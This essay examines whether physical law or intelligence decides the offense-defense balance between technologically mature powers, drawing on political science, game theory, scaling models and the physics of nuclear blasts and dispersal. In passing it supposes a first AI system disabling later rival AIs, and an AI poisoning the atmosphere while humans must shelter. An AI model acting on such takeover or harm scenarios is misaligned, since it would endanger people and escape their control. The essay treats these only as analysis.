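# Whether physical law or intelligence sets the balance between attack and defense at technological maturity

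## What the offense-defense balance measures and what technological maturity means

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war and international politics, compares the resources needed for an attack with those needed to prevent it from succeeding. Scholars have mostly applied it to the weapons of a particular period, such as siege cannon, tanks or nuclear missiles, and asked whether these made conquest easier or harder. A more abstract version of the question concerns technological maturity, the point at which a civilization can build anything that physics permits. Suppose that two powers on neighboring planets have both reached this point, and that one holds a settlement of a million people, with its own power plant, that the other wants. The question is whether taking the settlement would require more or fewer resources than keeping it.

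According to one argument, intelligence cancels out between such equals, so physical law alone sets the balance between attack and defense. Testing this claim requires precise definitions of "cheaper" and "anything that physics permits."

### A ratio of costs

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. The same ratio works for other goals if we divide the attacker's cost of reaching a stated objective by the defender's cost of preventing it. A contest is defense-dominant if the ratio is above one and offense-dominant if it is below one.

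Suppose the defender spends 100 units on guarding the settlement, and an attacker would have to spend 300 to capture it. The ratio is 3, so the contest is defense-dominant. An attacker with 400 units can still win, while an attacker who has the 300 but values the settlement at only 200 has no reason to try. The ratio measures how much the attacker must spend for each unit the defender spends. Predicting the outcome of a war also requires knowing each side's budget and the value of the prize.

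Glaser and Kaufmann also assumed that both sides choose the best forces and strategies open to them, so a general who loses a strong position through incompetence has not shifted the balance.

### Why one contest has several balances

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, a July 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, shows how easily the ratio changes. It argues against the hope that defensive inventions alone will make AI and biotechnology safe, but its examples are general and use three invented countries: Countryland on open plains, Nationplace in the mountains and Stateground along an exposed coast.

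If Countryland tries to take half of Nationplace, the mountains make attack three times as expensive as defense, so the ratio is 3. If it wants all of Nationplace, the ratio drops to 1, because a small population then has to defend the whole country. Invading Stateground would cost half as much as defending its coast, a ratio of 1/2. If Nationplace tried to take half of Countryland, the ratio would be 1/6, because Nationplace has put its military effort into attack and the land it wants is flat and open.

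Because the balance depends on objectives, improving the defense against a limited attack can lead to a larger one. If Nationplace makes a limited land grab somewhat harder but leaves its defenses thin across the country as a whole, Countryland may decide to try to conquer the whole country.

When either of two rivals might strike first, the balance matters in both directions. The essay, drawing on Glaser and Kaufmann, multiplies the two ratios and calls the product the compound balance. For Countryland and Nationplace, the compound balance is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

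To see what this number means, let a₁ and d₁ be Countryland's costs of attack and defense, and a₂ and d₂ those of Nationplace. The two balances are a₁/d₂ and a₂/d₁, and their product is a₁a₂/(d₁d₂). Each unit Nationplace spends on attack forces Countryland to spend 6 on defense, and each unit Nationplace spends on defense forces Countryland to spend 3 on attack. The corresponding figures for Countryland's spending are 1/3 and 1/6. Countryland is therefore at a disadvantage in both attack and defense, but for each country, a unit spent on attack forces the other to spend twice as much as a unit spent on defense does.

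The essay concludes that both countries have an incentive to attack. This goes a little further than the algebra supports, because an attack can cost less than the opponent's defense but more than the attacker's own. Suppose that Nationplace's attack costs 10 and its defense costs 1, while Countryland's attack costs 3 and its defense 60. The two ratios are still 3 and 1/6, but Nationplace would now pay ten times as much to attack as to defend itself. A product below one does guarantee that at least one of the rivals finds attack cheaper than its own defense.

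In the essay's last example, which adds a third country, Countryland builds impenetrable walls along its borders. This raises the ratio for Nationplace's attack from 1/6 to 1, and the compound balance from 1/2 to 3. But Stateground has secretly stockpiled contagious biological weapons, and it has held back only for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, which the walls now prevent. If this lowers the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground to 1/50, the geometric mean of the two pairs is about 1/4, so a purely defensive structure has made the whole system offense-dominant. The essay leaves open whether an average is the right way to combine the pairs, and one could reasonably give more weight to the conflicts that would do the most harm.

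### Seizing, denying and destroying

In all of these examples the attacker wants to own territory, but attackers can have other aims. Seizing the settlement means taking it over with its people and power plant intact. Denying it means stopping its owner from using it, for instance by a blockade. Destroying it means ruining it for everyone. The costs below are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary with the attacker's aim, even for the same target.

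| Objective | Cost of attack | Cost of prevention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| Destroy | 60 | 120 | 0.5 |
| Deny | 40 | 160 | 0.25 |

Part of this ordering follows from logic and would hold under any laws of physics. An attacker who seizes or destroys the power plant also stops its owner from using it, so the resources needed to deny its use never exceed those needed to seize or destroy it. A defender who wants to guarantee continued use has to prevent capture and destruction as well as interruption. The ratio for denial is therefore never higher than the other two. Destruction also tends to take fewer resources than seizure, because whoever holds a thing can usually wreck it with little extra effort, though a planet would be an exception. Where the value of one falls on this scale depends on the weapons, the target and the distance between the two sides, so it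 can't be worked out from logic alone.

Much of the disagreement about the balance comes from confusing these objectives. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, an online essay, defines the balance as a comparison between protecting resources and conquering or destroying them, which combines two tasks of very different difficulty. Another essay, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that the balance is stable over the long run because deaths in war per person varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no trend. This is much weaker evidence about conquest than about killing. On the Western Front of the First World War, trenches and machine guns made ground extremely hard to take, and the line barely moved while the armies killed each other in huge numbers.

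Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because the balance depends on whether the attacker wants to seize a country or destroy it. Lynn-Jones (2001) reports in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* that most proponents of the theory believe nuclear weapons shifted the balance far toward the defense. A state that conquers a nuclear power is likely to be destroyed in return if the victim has a second strike, meaning forces that survive the first attack and can retaliate. The conqueror would lose far more than it gained, so a weak country can hold off a strong one. Yet neither country can physically protect its cities against a large nuclear attack, so offense dominates when the aim is destruction.

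Even the first half of that verdict depends on counting expected retaliation among the attacker's losses, because the defender's missiles do not physically stop an invasion at the border. The political scientist Richard Betts is among those who reject calling nuclear weapons defensive.

### Technological maturity

The term "technological maturity" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as the attainment of capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In a military contest, a technologically mature actor has nearly every capability that physical law allows, including weapons, sensors, shields and factories.

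Bostrom also hypothesizes, according to the wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture*, that people will eventually obtain all the technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development does not cease. Someone who doubts this forecast can still find the concept of technological maturity useful, much as the theory of an ideal engine is useful for setting limits on real ones.

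Applying the idea of technological maturity to a war means assuming that the relevant physics is already known and that both sides have equal knowledge. Undiscovered laws might permit a weapon or a shield that nobody can now assess, and any conclusion about the balance would then have to change. Bostrom's definition describes a single civilization, and if only one of two opponents has reached maturity, the result will mostly reflect its lead.

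Two powers with equal knowledge can have unequal resources. One might control a single planet and the other a thousand star systems. At a ratio of 10, the planet's defender has a very large advantage per unit of resources, but it still loses to an opponent that can commit twenty times as much. A mature civilization may also know how to build the best possible shield but have none ready when an attack comes, and it may know everything about sensors without knowing where its enemy has hidden a particular fleet.

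Maturity simplifies the two-way balance. Suppose the two powers are identical, with the same knowledge, the same resources and equally exposed homes. Each direction of attack then has the same ratio r, the compound balance is r², and r and r² fall on the same side of one. If one power lives on a single planet and the other in scattered habitats, the two ratios can differ again, even though both powers have the same knowledge.

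### The security dilemma and the dispute over measurement

Political scientists care about the balance largely because of the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis set out in an influential 1978 article. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that the dilemma arises when many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. As a result, states that only want to be left alone can end up in an arms race or at war.

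The cost ratio affects how far an arms race escalates. If each side treats every new weapon on the other side as a possible means of attack, it may spend just enough to offset it. With a ratio of 2, an initial increase of 10 then leads to responses of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. With a ratio of 1/2, the responses are 20, 40, 80 and so on, and the race has no natural end. Jervis distinguished the question of relative cost from the question of whether existing forces do better by striking first or by waiting. The two often go together, but not always. Missiles that are easy to destroy on the ground create pressure to fire early in a crisis, whatever they cost to build.

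This reasoning leads to the main prediction of offense-defense theory, that war is more likely when offense has the advantage. The historical evidence for it is disputed. Stephen Van Evera, one of the theory's leading defenders, found that the record confirmed it very clearly. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 2013) examined wars between European states and called the support "decidedly mixed". *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examined railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology can sometimes favor offense or defense, but that beliefs about a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. Statistical tests in *Offense-defense theory* (Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney 2005) also cast doubt on the theory. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024)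 challenges the assumption that offensive advantage is always bad. It presents a formal model, developed with Bressler and Dafoe, in which a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under some conditions.

These findings concern whether the balance causes wars. Even if it doesn't, it could still describe relative cost well. The more serious objection for this question is that nobody can measure the balance. Lynn-Jones counts four rival definitions. One treats the balance as a single value for the whole world, set by the technology of the day. Van Evera's version adds geography, military doctrine, alliances and the popularity of governments, which led Betts to call it a "gross megavariable". Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance only between two particular states. A fourth approach gives most weight to skill and how states use their forces. Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations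 of offense-defense theory*, tested a theory of this kind and found that strategic and tactical choices explain more than technology does.

Lynn-Jones compares the problem to measuring inflation, where the idea is clear enough but any actual index is somewhat arbitrary. He proposes a thought experiment in which the US Army stages a battle each year at its training center in California. The defending commander gets a fixed budget to buy any conventional weapons at current prices. The attacker has the same choice of weapons and prices, and they repeat the exercise with a larger attacking budget each time until the attacker wins, say, 90 percent of the time. The balance is the attacker's final budget relative to the defender's.

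At technological maturity, every military technology that physics permits would be available, and building it would take only energy, matter and time. This removes some of the measurement problem. Governments have often misjudged what new weapons would do, but an actor that had learned everything useful about weapons would not misjudge them out of ignorance. However, if tactics matter more than equipment, as Biddle's result suggests, two equally knowledgeable commanders could still get very different results from the same technology, depending on what each conceals from the other. Lynn-Jones also excluded nuclear weapons from his exercise because they might give the defender an absolute advantage, but an analysis of conflict at the limits of physics has to include them and any more destructive weapons.

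## The argument that physics decides a contest between equals

Writers on war in the far future often assume that physics will decide it. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between two civilizations of roughly equal strength that have both finished their "tech tree", the branching list of inventions in a strategy game. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who retold the scenario for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, described the two sides as having nothing useful left to invent. Both writers then discuss what lasers, projectiles and ships could do under known physics, and leave out the relative skill of the commanders.

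This reasoning has four premises:

1. Each side knows every technology that could help it.
2. Each side plays as well as possible.
3. When both sides play as well as possible, the result depends only on the rules and the starting position.
4. The rules of war are the laws of physics.

If all four are true and the two powers start out equal, neither can win by being cleverer. Anyone who knew enough physics could work out whether attack or defense takes fewer resources without knowing who will be fighting.

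### Support from game theory

The premise about perfect play comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Later writers drew from a 1913 paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo the theorem that either White has a winning strategy, or Black has one, or both can force a draw. Larson (2010), in *Zermelo 1913*, found that the theorem follows from Zermelo's claims but that his arguments for them were incomplete. Dénes König filled one of the gaps in 1927. Larson notes that the reasoning also applies to other two-player games with no element of chance and a finite number of possible positions.

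A small game shows how this works. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces three counters loses, because taking one leaves two, taking two leaves one, and the opponent can take whatever is left. A player who faces four should therefore take one and leave three. By the same reasoning, the player to move loses if the number of counters is a multiple of three and wins otherwise. If both players know this, the size of the starting pile determines whether the first player wins.

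Now suppose players may take up to three counters at a time. The losing piles become the multiples of four, so a player who moves first with four counters loses instead of winning. Changing the rule or the pile can change who wins, but more intelligence can't help a player who already plays perfectly.

Unlike chess players, commanders usually can't see the whole field, and they often have to act without knowing what the enemy is doing at the same moment. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games like this if each player has a finite number of strategies and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value, an average result that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from beating.

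Suppose a defender has a power plant worth 2 and a warehouse worth 1, but can guard only one of them. An attacker who strikes the unguarded site destroys it. If the defender always guarded the power plant, the attacker would always hit the warehouse. The defender does best by guarding the power plant two thirds of the time, at random, which keeps the average loss to 2/3 whatever the attacker does. The attacker can guarantee the same average loss by striking the power plant one third of the time, also at random.

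The rules here determine the average result, but two powers that fight only once could get any of three results. When both sides play perfectly, the defender loses nothing in four cases out of nine, the warehouse in another four, and the power plant in one.

### Resources and preparation

Removing one player's queen at the start of a chess game leaves the rules unchanged but probably changes the result. In *The Strategy of Conquest*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017) modeled how empires form out of many small kingdoms. The outcome depended on the technology of war, the kingdoms' resources and the pattern of borders between them. Physical law limits what a kingdom can do with its iron, but it doesn't determine how much iron the kingdom has or who its neighbors are.

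Millidge concludes that defenders would have a strong advantage in a war between galaxies, but only if they were as capable and wary as their attackers. Even a civilization with the same technology as its enemy would take far fewer resources to destroy if it had built everything around stars whose positions are easy to predict.

One could reply that a perfect player would never have built this way. This saves the argument, but only by starting the game before anyone has built anything. The conclusion then applies only to powers that have prepared perfectly for each other from the beginning, and such pairs would be much rarer than pairs with equal knowledge.

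### Bargaining and the choice between equilibria

In a symmetric zero-sum game, two identical players always get an even result on average, whatever the laws of physics are. That result could be two intact powers behind shields that take few resources to build, or two ruined powers. Both outcomes have the same payoff in a zero-sum game, but the powers would prefer to remain intact.

When both sides can lose, or both can gain, perfect play may no longer lead to a single result. Suppose two powers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or attack, with the following invented payoffs. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

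| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A attacks | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best by holding back if it expects B to hold back, and by attacking if it expects B to attack. The same is true for B, so peace and war are both equilibria, meaning that neither power can do better by changing its choice alone. Each side has the same weapons, resources and intelligence in both equilibria. The equilibria differ in what each power expects of the other, which may depend on their history or on whether they can make credible promises.

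Two powers that can both foresee the result of a war also have a reason to agree on terms and avoid the losses of fighting. Wiblin suggests that an attacker with a concrete goal, such as stopping another civilization from doing something it dislikes, might achieve it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade. The balance between attack and defense would still affect the terms, because it affects what each side could get by fighting.

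Fearon modeled this kind of bargaining over territory. He uses "defense dominance" to mean that gaining more land does little to improve a state's chances of winning a war, which is different from the cost ratio. When this condition holds, bargaining eventually leads to a stable division of territory, almost regardless of who held what at the start. This gives the physics argument some support.

A cheaper defense doesn't always leave both sides better off. In Trager's model, states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one. With a moderate offensive advantage, they have to pay for large arsenals to deter attacks, and the wars that do happen are big. A large offensive advantage makes war more likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker.

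### Whether anyone could play perfectly

Zermelo's theorem guarantees that a best strategy exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find it. If a power has 300 ships and each can turn left or right, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible sets of orders for a single move. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could check every set of orders one by one.

War might have a shortcut like the one in the game with counters, where a player who knows about multiples of three doesn't have to examine every line of play, but nobody has shown that it does. If it doesn't, even mature powers would play imperfectly, and the one with more computing power could look further ahead and keep that lead indefinitely.

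Such a lead would still have a physical basis, because computers need energy and matter. Two powers with equal resources might devote different amounts to intelligence. Millidge points out that densely packed computers can support faster and more powerful minds, because signals travel shorter distances, but are also easier to target. A power that spreads its computers out to survive an attack would therefore think more slowly.

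Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, considers how opponents might behave if they could see very far ahead. They might work through the whole sequence of weapons and countermeasures in advance, and not build anything that a later countermeasure would defeat. If they foresaw sonar good enough to find missile submarines, for example, they would never build the submarines. They would build the cheapest weapons that nothing can counter, and the defenses they needed to survive until they could use them. A war between mature powers might then involve only a small part of the weapons and defenses that physics permits.

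### When one side gets there first

The argument also assumes that both powers are mature when they fight. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein modeled what happens when one side has a head start. They were interested in AI systems, the first of which might want to disable later rivals, but the model applies more generally. The leader needs time to prepare an attack. The follower starts after a lag and then needs time to prepare a defense. The leader wins if preparing the attack takes less time than the lag and the defense preparation combined.

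Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the defense takes 3, and the follower starts 15 days after the leader. The follower's defense is ready on day 18, before the attack on day 30, so the follower survives. If the attack takes 6 days and the follower starts 60 days after the leader, the follower loses before it has started on a defense. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treated these times as averages with some random variation, the leader's chance of winning was about 0.3 percent in the first case and almost 100 percent in the second.

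Defense is faster than attack in both cases, which would favor the defender in a contest between equals, but a side that starts early can still win. How much the other side's late start matters depends on how quickly an attack can reach its target, and the side that is ahead also has to be willing to attack.

Unknown physics is a problem mainly for people trying to work out the answer today, which is why Millidge assumes no wormholes, no time travel and no way to exceed the speed of light. It doesn't refute the argument, since mature powers would know the true laws and still have to obey them. The premise that the rules are physical law needs a small correction, because some are mathematical, such as those that make encrypted messages hard to break.

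### Contests won by intelligence and contests won by materiel

Real opponents are unlikely to be exactly equal in intelligence, so it helps to know how much a small difference would matter. Tyre distinguishes contests in which a slight edge in intelligence makes up for a large shortage of resources from contests in which the better-supplied side wins anyway. Suppose two AI systems each control a fleet of drones, and one scores 100 on some intelligence scale while the other scores 150. Resources dominate if the less intelligent system needs only a few percent more drones to have an even chance, and intelligence dominates if it needs a thousand times as many.

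Tyre adds that this exchange rate may vary with the level of intelligence. In the game with counters, intelligence decides the result between beginners but gives no advantage between players who both know the winning rule. If war is like this, small differences in intelligence between technologically mature powers wouldn't matter, and physics and resources would decide the result. But if there is always more to gain by looking further ahead, the power with more computing could keep winning.

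Tyre also argues that the attacker's freedom to choose where to fight shifts the overall balance toward offense, because the defender has to prepare for every kind of attack and the attacker needs only one that works. If attack takes five times the resources of defense on land, three times at sea and half in the air, the attacker will attack by air. The ratio of attack to defense for the whole war would then be 1/2, rather than an average of the three.

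The effect becomes stronger as the number of options grows. Suppose that physics allows ten independent ways to attack a settlement, and that each has a 10 percent chance of taking fewer resources than the defense against it. The chance that all ten favor the defender is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. So the attacker has about a 65 percent chance of having at least one good option, even though each option on its own probably favors the defender.

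In a footnote, Tyre records a reader's objection to this. The argument seems to imply that Russia should have defeated Ukraine easily, because it could choose among many kinds of attack, but it did not. The reader also noted that an advantage on one front may not win the war. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but success in the Atlantic would not have meant victory overall.

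Tyre is unsure, but offers two possible explanations. Most attackers want to conquer a country rather than annihilate it, and Russia has nuclear weapons that could destroy Ukraine. History may also give a misleading impression, because very one-sided conflicts end quickly or never begin, and people remember the closely matched ones.

The first explanation seems stronger, and it narrows the original claim. An attacker can choose only methods that achieve its objective, and there are usually fewer ways to seize something than to destroy it. The advantage of choosing the front should therefore be greatest for an attacker that doesn't care what is left afterward.

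Tyre expects new technology to keep reopening the contest, as when mounted knights with stirrups replaced the phalanx, and longbows and firearms later made the knights vulnerable. Technological maturity would end this. The attacker would have to choose from a fixed list of methods, and the defender would know the whole list but would still have to spend resources guarding against every method on it.

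### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Even under fixed rules, the balance can depend on the size of the forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built models in which doubling both sides' spending can change who wins. For example, an attacker might need 3 million dollars to overcome a defense that costs 1 million, but 6 million might not be enough to overcome one that costs 2 million.

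One of their models describes an invasion. In the main example, the defender holds a front with 10 points where the enemy might break through, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to get past. Only so many troops can fight in one place before they get in each other's way, and this maximum counts as one unit. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can to the maximum.

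At each point under attack, the force that gets through equals the number of attackers minus twice the number of defenders. When the two armies are the same size, the formula gives these results:

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Growth helps the attacker at first because the attacker can break through in more places. But the defenders become denser everywhere, while no more than one unit of attackers can fit at any point. Once the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker would need more than one unit at some point to break through. From then on no attacking army can get through, however large, so the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is effectively infinite.

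Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944. A long Allied deception campaign made the Germans spread their forces over many possible landing sites, which gave the Allies local superiority on the beaches. The Allies were also close to the crowding limit, with serious congestion on Sword Beach. If both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more comfortably. The Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both forces had been much smaller.

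The same pattern appears in their model of software flaws. Suppose a program has 10 flaws and both sides search for them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found. If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. This rises to 2.5 if each finds five, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and reaches zero if each finds all ten.

In both models, the attacker exploits gaps when forces are small, and the defender eventually fills them. This requires that a fully defended point is safe, that the defender can fully defend every point if it spends enough, and that the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

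Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets these conditions. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of success, a quarter of the missiles will get through on average. Ten missiles would produce 2.5 hits and 100 would produce 25, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors against the larger attack. To close every gap, the ship would have to surround itself with a wall of interceptors, which would interfere with one another.

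### Whether this pattern reaches the limits of physics

Mature powers could field enormous forces, but one with few resources and a long front would still have gaps. The invasion model therefore does not imply that defense wins at technological maturity.

The result also depends on the crowding limit, which may not apply to every weapon. Tanks can't occupy the same ground, but many lasers can converge on one target because light beams pass through each other. If we remove the limit from the invasion model, the attacker can send its whole army to one point, where it meets only a tenth of the defenders. It then needs slightly more than a fifth of the defender's total strength to break through. The defender never catches up, because this ratio stays at about 0.2 however much both sides spend.

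Cunningham (2025), in deliberately loose notes on AI and the balance between attack and defense, draws a related distinction between holes that defenders can plug and holes they can only watch. If defenders can plug the holes they find, better searching by both sides eventually favors defense, because the holes run out. It favors attack if defenders can only watch the holes, because each new one further stretches their limited attention. Software holes can be plugged with patches, but a defender in open space can't plug the directions from which a projectile might come and has to keep watching them.

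Cunningham also gives an example in which perfect knowledge on both sides favors the attacker. If a forger and an inspector both know every visible sign of authenticity, the forger can reproduce all of them, and the inspector has nothing left to check.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model only one round of fighting, without reinforcements or repeated waves of attack. They expect the pattern to hold in longer wars but haven't tested this in depth.

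### The historical record

If technology strongly affected the balance, the enormous technological changes of the past few centuries should have shifted it noticeably. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok relies on the lack of a trend in war deaths and also looks for a trend in computing and biology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks.

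Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold the land it has taken, and a hacker needs secure computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps each side attack but also makes it harder for each side to defend itself. In *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, Tabarrok adds that people respond to new threats by spending more on protection. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective countermeasure that cost less than losing the ship.

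Other writers think the balance has changed many times. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, describes it as constantly shifting for social, economic and political reasons as well as technological ones. Castles gave defenders the advantage for much of the medieval period, but only societies with suitable political and economic structures could build them. Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, and calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is merely easier than usual. Both views can be right if the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's has varied a lot but rarely fallen below one.

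The reply *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* treats war deaths as a poor measure of the balance and looks at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled much less than 1 percent. This suggests a long-run trend toward successful conquest, although better administration could also explain why states have grown.

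The reply also points out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. In Tabarrok's data, which begin in 1400, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 0.1 percent of the world's population, but several in each later century did. One reader responded that wars may simply have become more widespread. By this reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the local population, but it barely affected the global death rate because it involved only one country.

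A group conquered during a temporary period of offensive advantage may never recover its power, even if the balance between attack and defense later returns to its stable long-run average.

The reply's most important point for mature powers is that a weapon might not threaten its user. Tabarrok's explanation assumes that attackers need protection from their own inventions. But an AI that no longer depended on human labor could poison the atmosphere without much danger to itself, while humans would have to live in sealed shelters. Two mature civilizations that both knew how to make the poison could differ in the same way if one consisted of biological creatures and the other of machines, because only the biological one would need protection from it.

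## Whether destroying takes less energy than protecting

Besides the choice of fronts, attackers might have an advantage because physics may make things easier to wreck than to protect. Seth Herd argued for this in the LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, which considers a world where many rival groups control powerful AI systems. In a footnote, Herd wrote that explosions are harder to stop than to set off by surprise.

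One reader replied that growing resources should help attackers and defenders about equally. Herd answered that physics seems to favor offense, because it is fairly easy to release a lot of energy in a chosen place and very hard to build anything that could withstand a nuclear weapon, let alone an exploding star. Herd also thought the full picture was more complicated and the true balance was unknown.

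Two separate arguments could support Herd's claim. The entropy argument is that there are many more ways for a city to be in ruins than in working order. The energy argument is that a nuclear weapon releases far more energy than the bonds in any wall can absorb.

### Disorder and the cost of causing it

Entropy measures how many ways a state can come about. *Entropy as Time's Arrow*, part of the online physics reference HyperPhysics, illustrates this with two dice. Six combinations add up to seven and only one adds up to two, so seven is more likely. Similarly, almost every rearrangement of a house's bricks is a heap, so a random change to the house is much more likely to damage it than improve it.

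This explains the direction in which things tend to change, but not how much energy an attacker needs to start the change. At ordinary temperature and pressure, graphite is a more stable form of carbon than diamond, so a diamond would release a little energy by turning into graphite. Diamonds last anyway because strong bonds between their atoms would have to break first, and at room temperature the atoms almost never have enough energy for that. Similarly, a breath of air can destroy a house of cards but not a granite block, even though both have far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones.

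Entropy sets a minimum on the energy needed to restore order, but that minimum is small. If equal numbers of two kinds of atoms are thoroughly mixed at room temperature and form an ideal mixture, separating them takes at least 0.018 electronvolts of work per atom. Breaking the bonds in a solid takes a few electronvolts per atom, more than a hundred times as much. If builders had to supply only the minimum that entropy requires, repairing a wall could take less energy than smashing it. Builders today use vastly more than the minimum, though technologically mature ones might get closer to it.

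The number of ruined states also depends on the design. Suppose a settlement has three generators, each either working or broken, which gives eight possible combinations. The settlement has power in only one of the eight if it needs all three generators, but in seven if it needs just one. A defender who keeps enough spares can make the working states more common than the ruined ones.

Entropy does help an attacker who blockades a settlement. The chemistry text *How To Measure Disorder* explains that living things need a constant supply of energy-rich compounds and have to get rid of disordered waste, so an organism sealed in an airtight steel coffin soon runs down. A settlement has similar needs, and its waste includes heat that could give away its position. An attacker who cuts off its supplies can wait for it to run down. But counting disordered states doesn't help to estimate how many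 resources the blockade takes.

### Chemical bonds and nuclear reactions

The energy argument is stronger because it compares actual quantities. Electrical forces hold every solid object together, including any armor a mature civilization could build from atoms. It takes about 4 electronvolts per atom to separate iron into individual atoms, and about 7 for diamond.

Nuclear reactions rearrange protons and neutrons (nucleons), which are held together by a much stronger force. Splitting uranium releases almost a million electronvolts per nucleon, and fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases about 3.5 million.

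Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release about 8 × 10¹³ joules, the energy of nearly 20,000 tons of TNT. This is enough to turn about 11,000 tons of iron, or 1,400 tons of diamond, into separate atoms.

Armor could compete with gunpowder and TNT because both depended on chemical bonds. Nuclear weapons draw on the forces inside atomic nuclei, which release far more energy, and no improvement in alloys or ceramics can make up for the difference. The most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000 °C, while the fireball of a nuclear weapon starts at tens of millions of degrees. The matter inside a neutron star is much denser and stronger than anything made of atoms, but it would fly apart without the star's gravity. Under known physics, then, no material could survive direct contact with a nuclear explosion.

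This doesn't mean that attack takes fewer resources. The energy is already in the nuclei, so neither side has to supply it. The attacker needs resources to obtain the fuel, build the weapon and get it to the target. The same fuel is available to the defender, who can't use nuclear power to make chemical bonds stronger but can use it to dig tunnels, move habitats and manufacture spares.

### Distance and dispersal

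Few targets have to survive direct contact with an explosion. In air or rock, an explosion's energy spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance from its center. The distance at which the blast can still wreck a building therefore grows with the cube root of the energy released, called the weapon's yield. Doubling that distance takes eight times the yield, and increasing it tenfold takes a thousand times.

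In empty space, there is no air to carry a nuclear weapon's blast. The weapon's X-rays spread over the surface of a growing sphere, so doubling the distance at which they do a given amount of damage takes only four times the energy.

Suppose a 1-kiloton weapon wrecks ordinary buildings within half a kilometer. A single weapon would then need a yield of 1,000 kilotons to destroy a round town of a million people with a radius of 5 kilometers.

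Now suppose the same people live in 100 round villages, each with a radius of half a kilometer. The villages cover the same total area as the town, but they stand 20 kilometers apart in a square grid. A single explosion in the middle would have to reach about 127 kilometers to destroy the villages at the corners. By the cube rule, this would take roughly 16 million kilotons. The real figure would probably be higher, because much of such a large blast would escape upward out of the atmosphere.

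But an attacker who knows where the villages are can send 100 weapons of 1 kiloton each. Their combined yield is 100 kilotons, a tenth of the yield of the single weapon that could destroy the town. One large explosion uses much of its energy destroying the center many times over, while small explosions spread the damage more evenly.

Spreading out prevents the attacker from destroying the whole settlement with one weapon of any practical size. The attacker now has to deliver 100 weapons, and the defender has a chance to stop each of them. The settlement doesn't take more energy to destroy than before, since the attacker could have used small weapons against the town as well. Whether spreading out is worthwhile depends on the cost of delivering a weapon compared with the cost of the extra roads, power lines and spare equipment.

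### Deep tunnels

A defender can also put rock between the target and the explosion. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) examined how well nuclear weapons could destroy bunkers and tunnels. Potential adversaries of the United States had an estimated 10,000 such targets. Most of their deep command centers and missile tunnels were less than 250 meters down, but a few were at 500 or even 700 meters.

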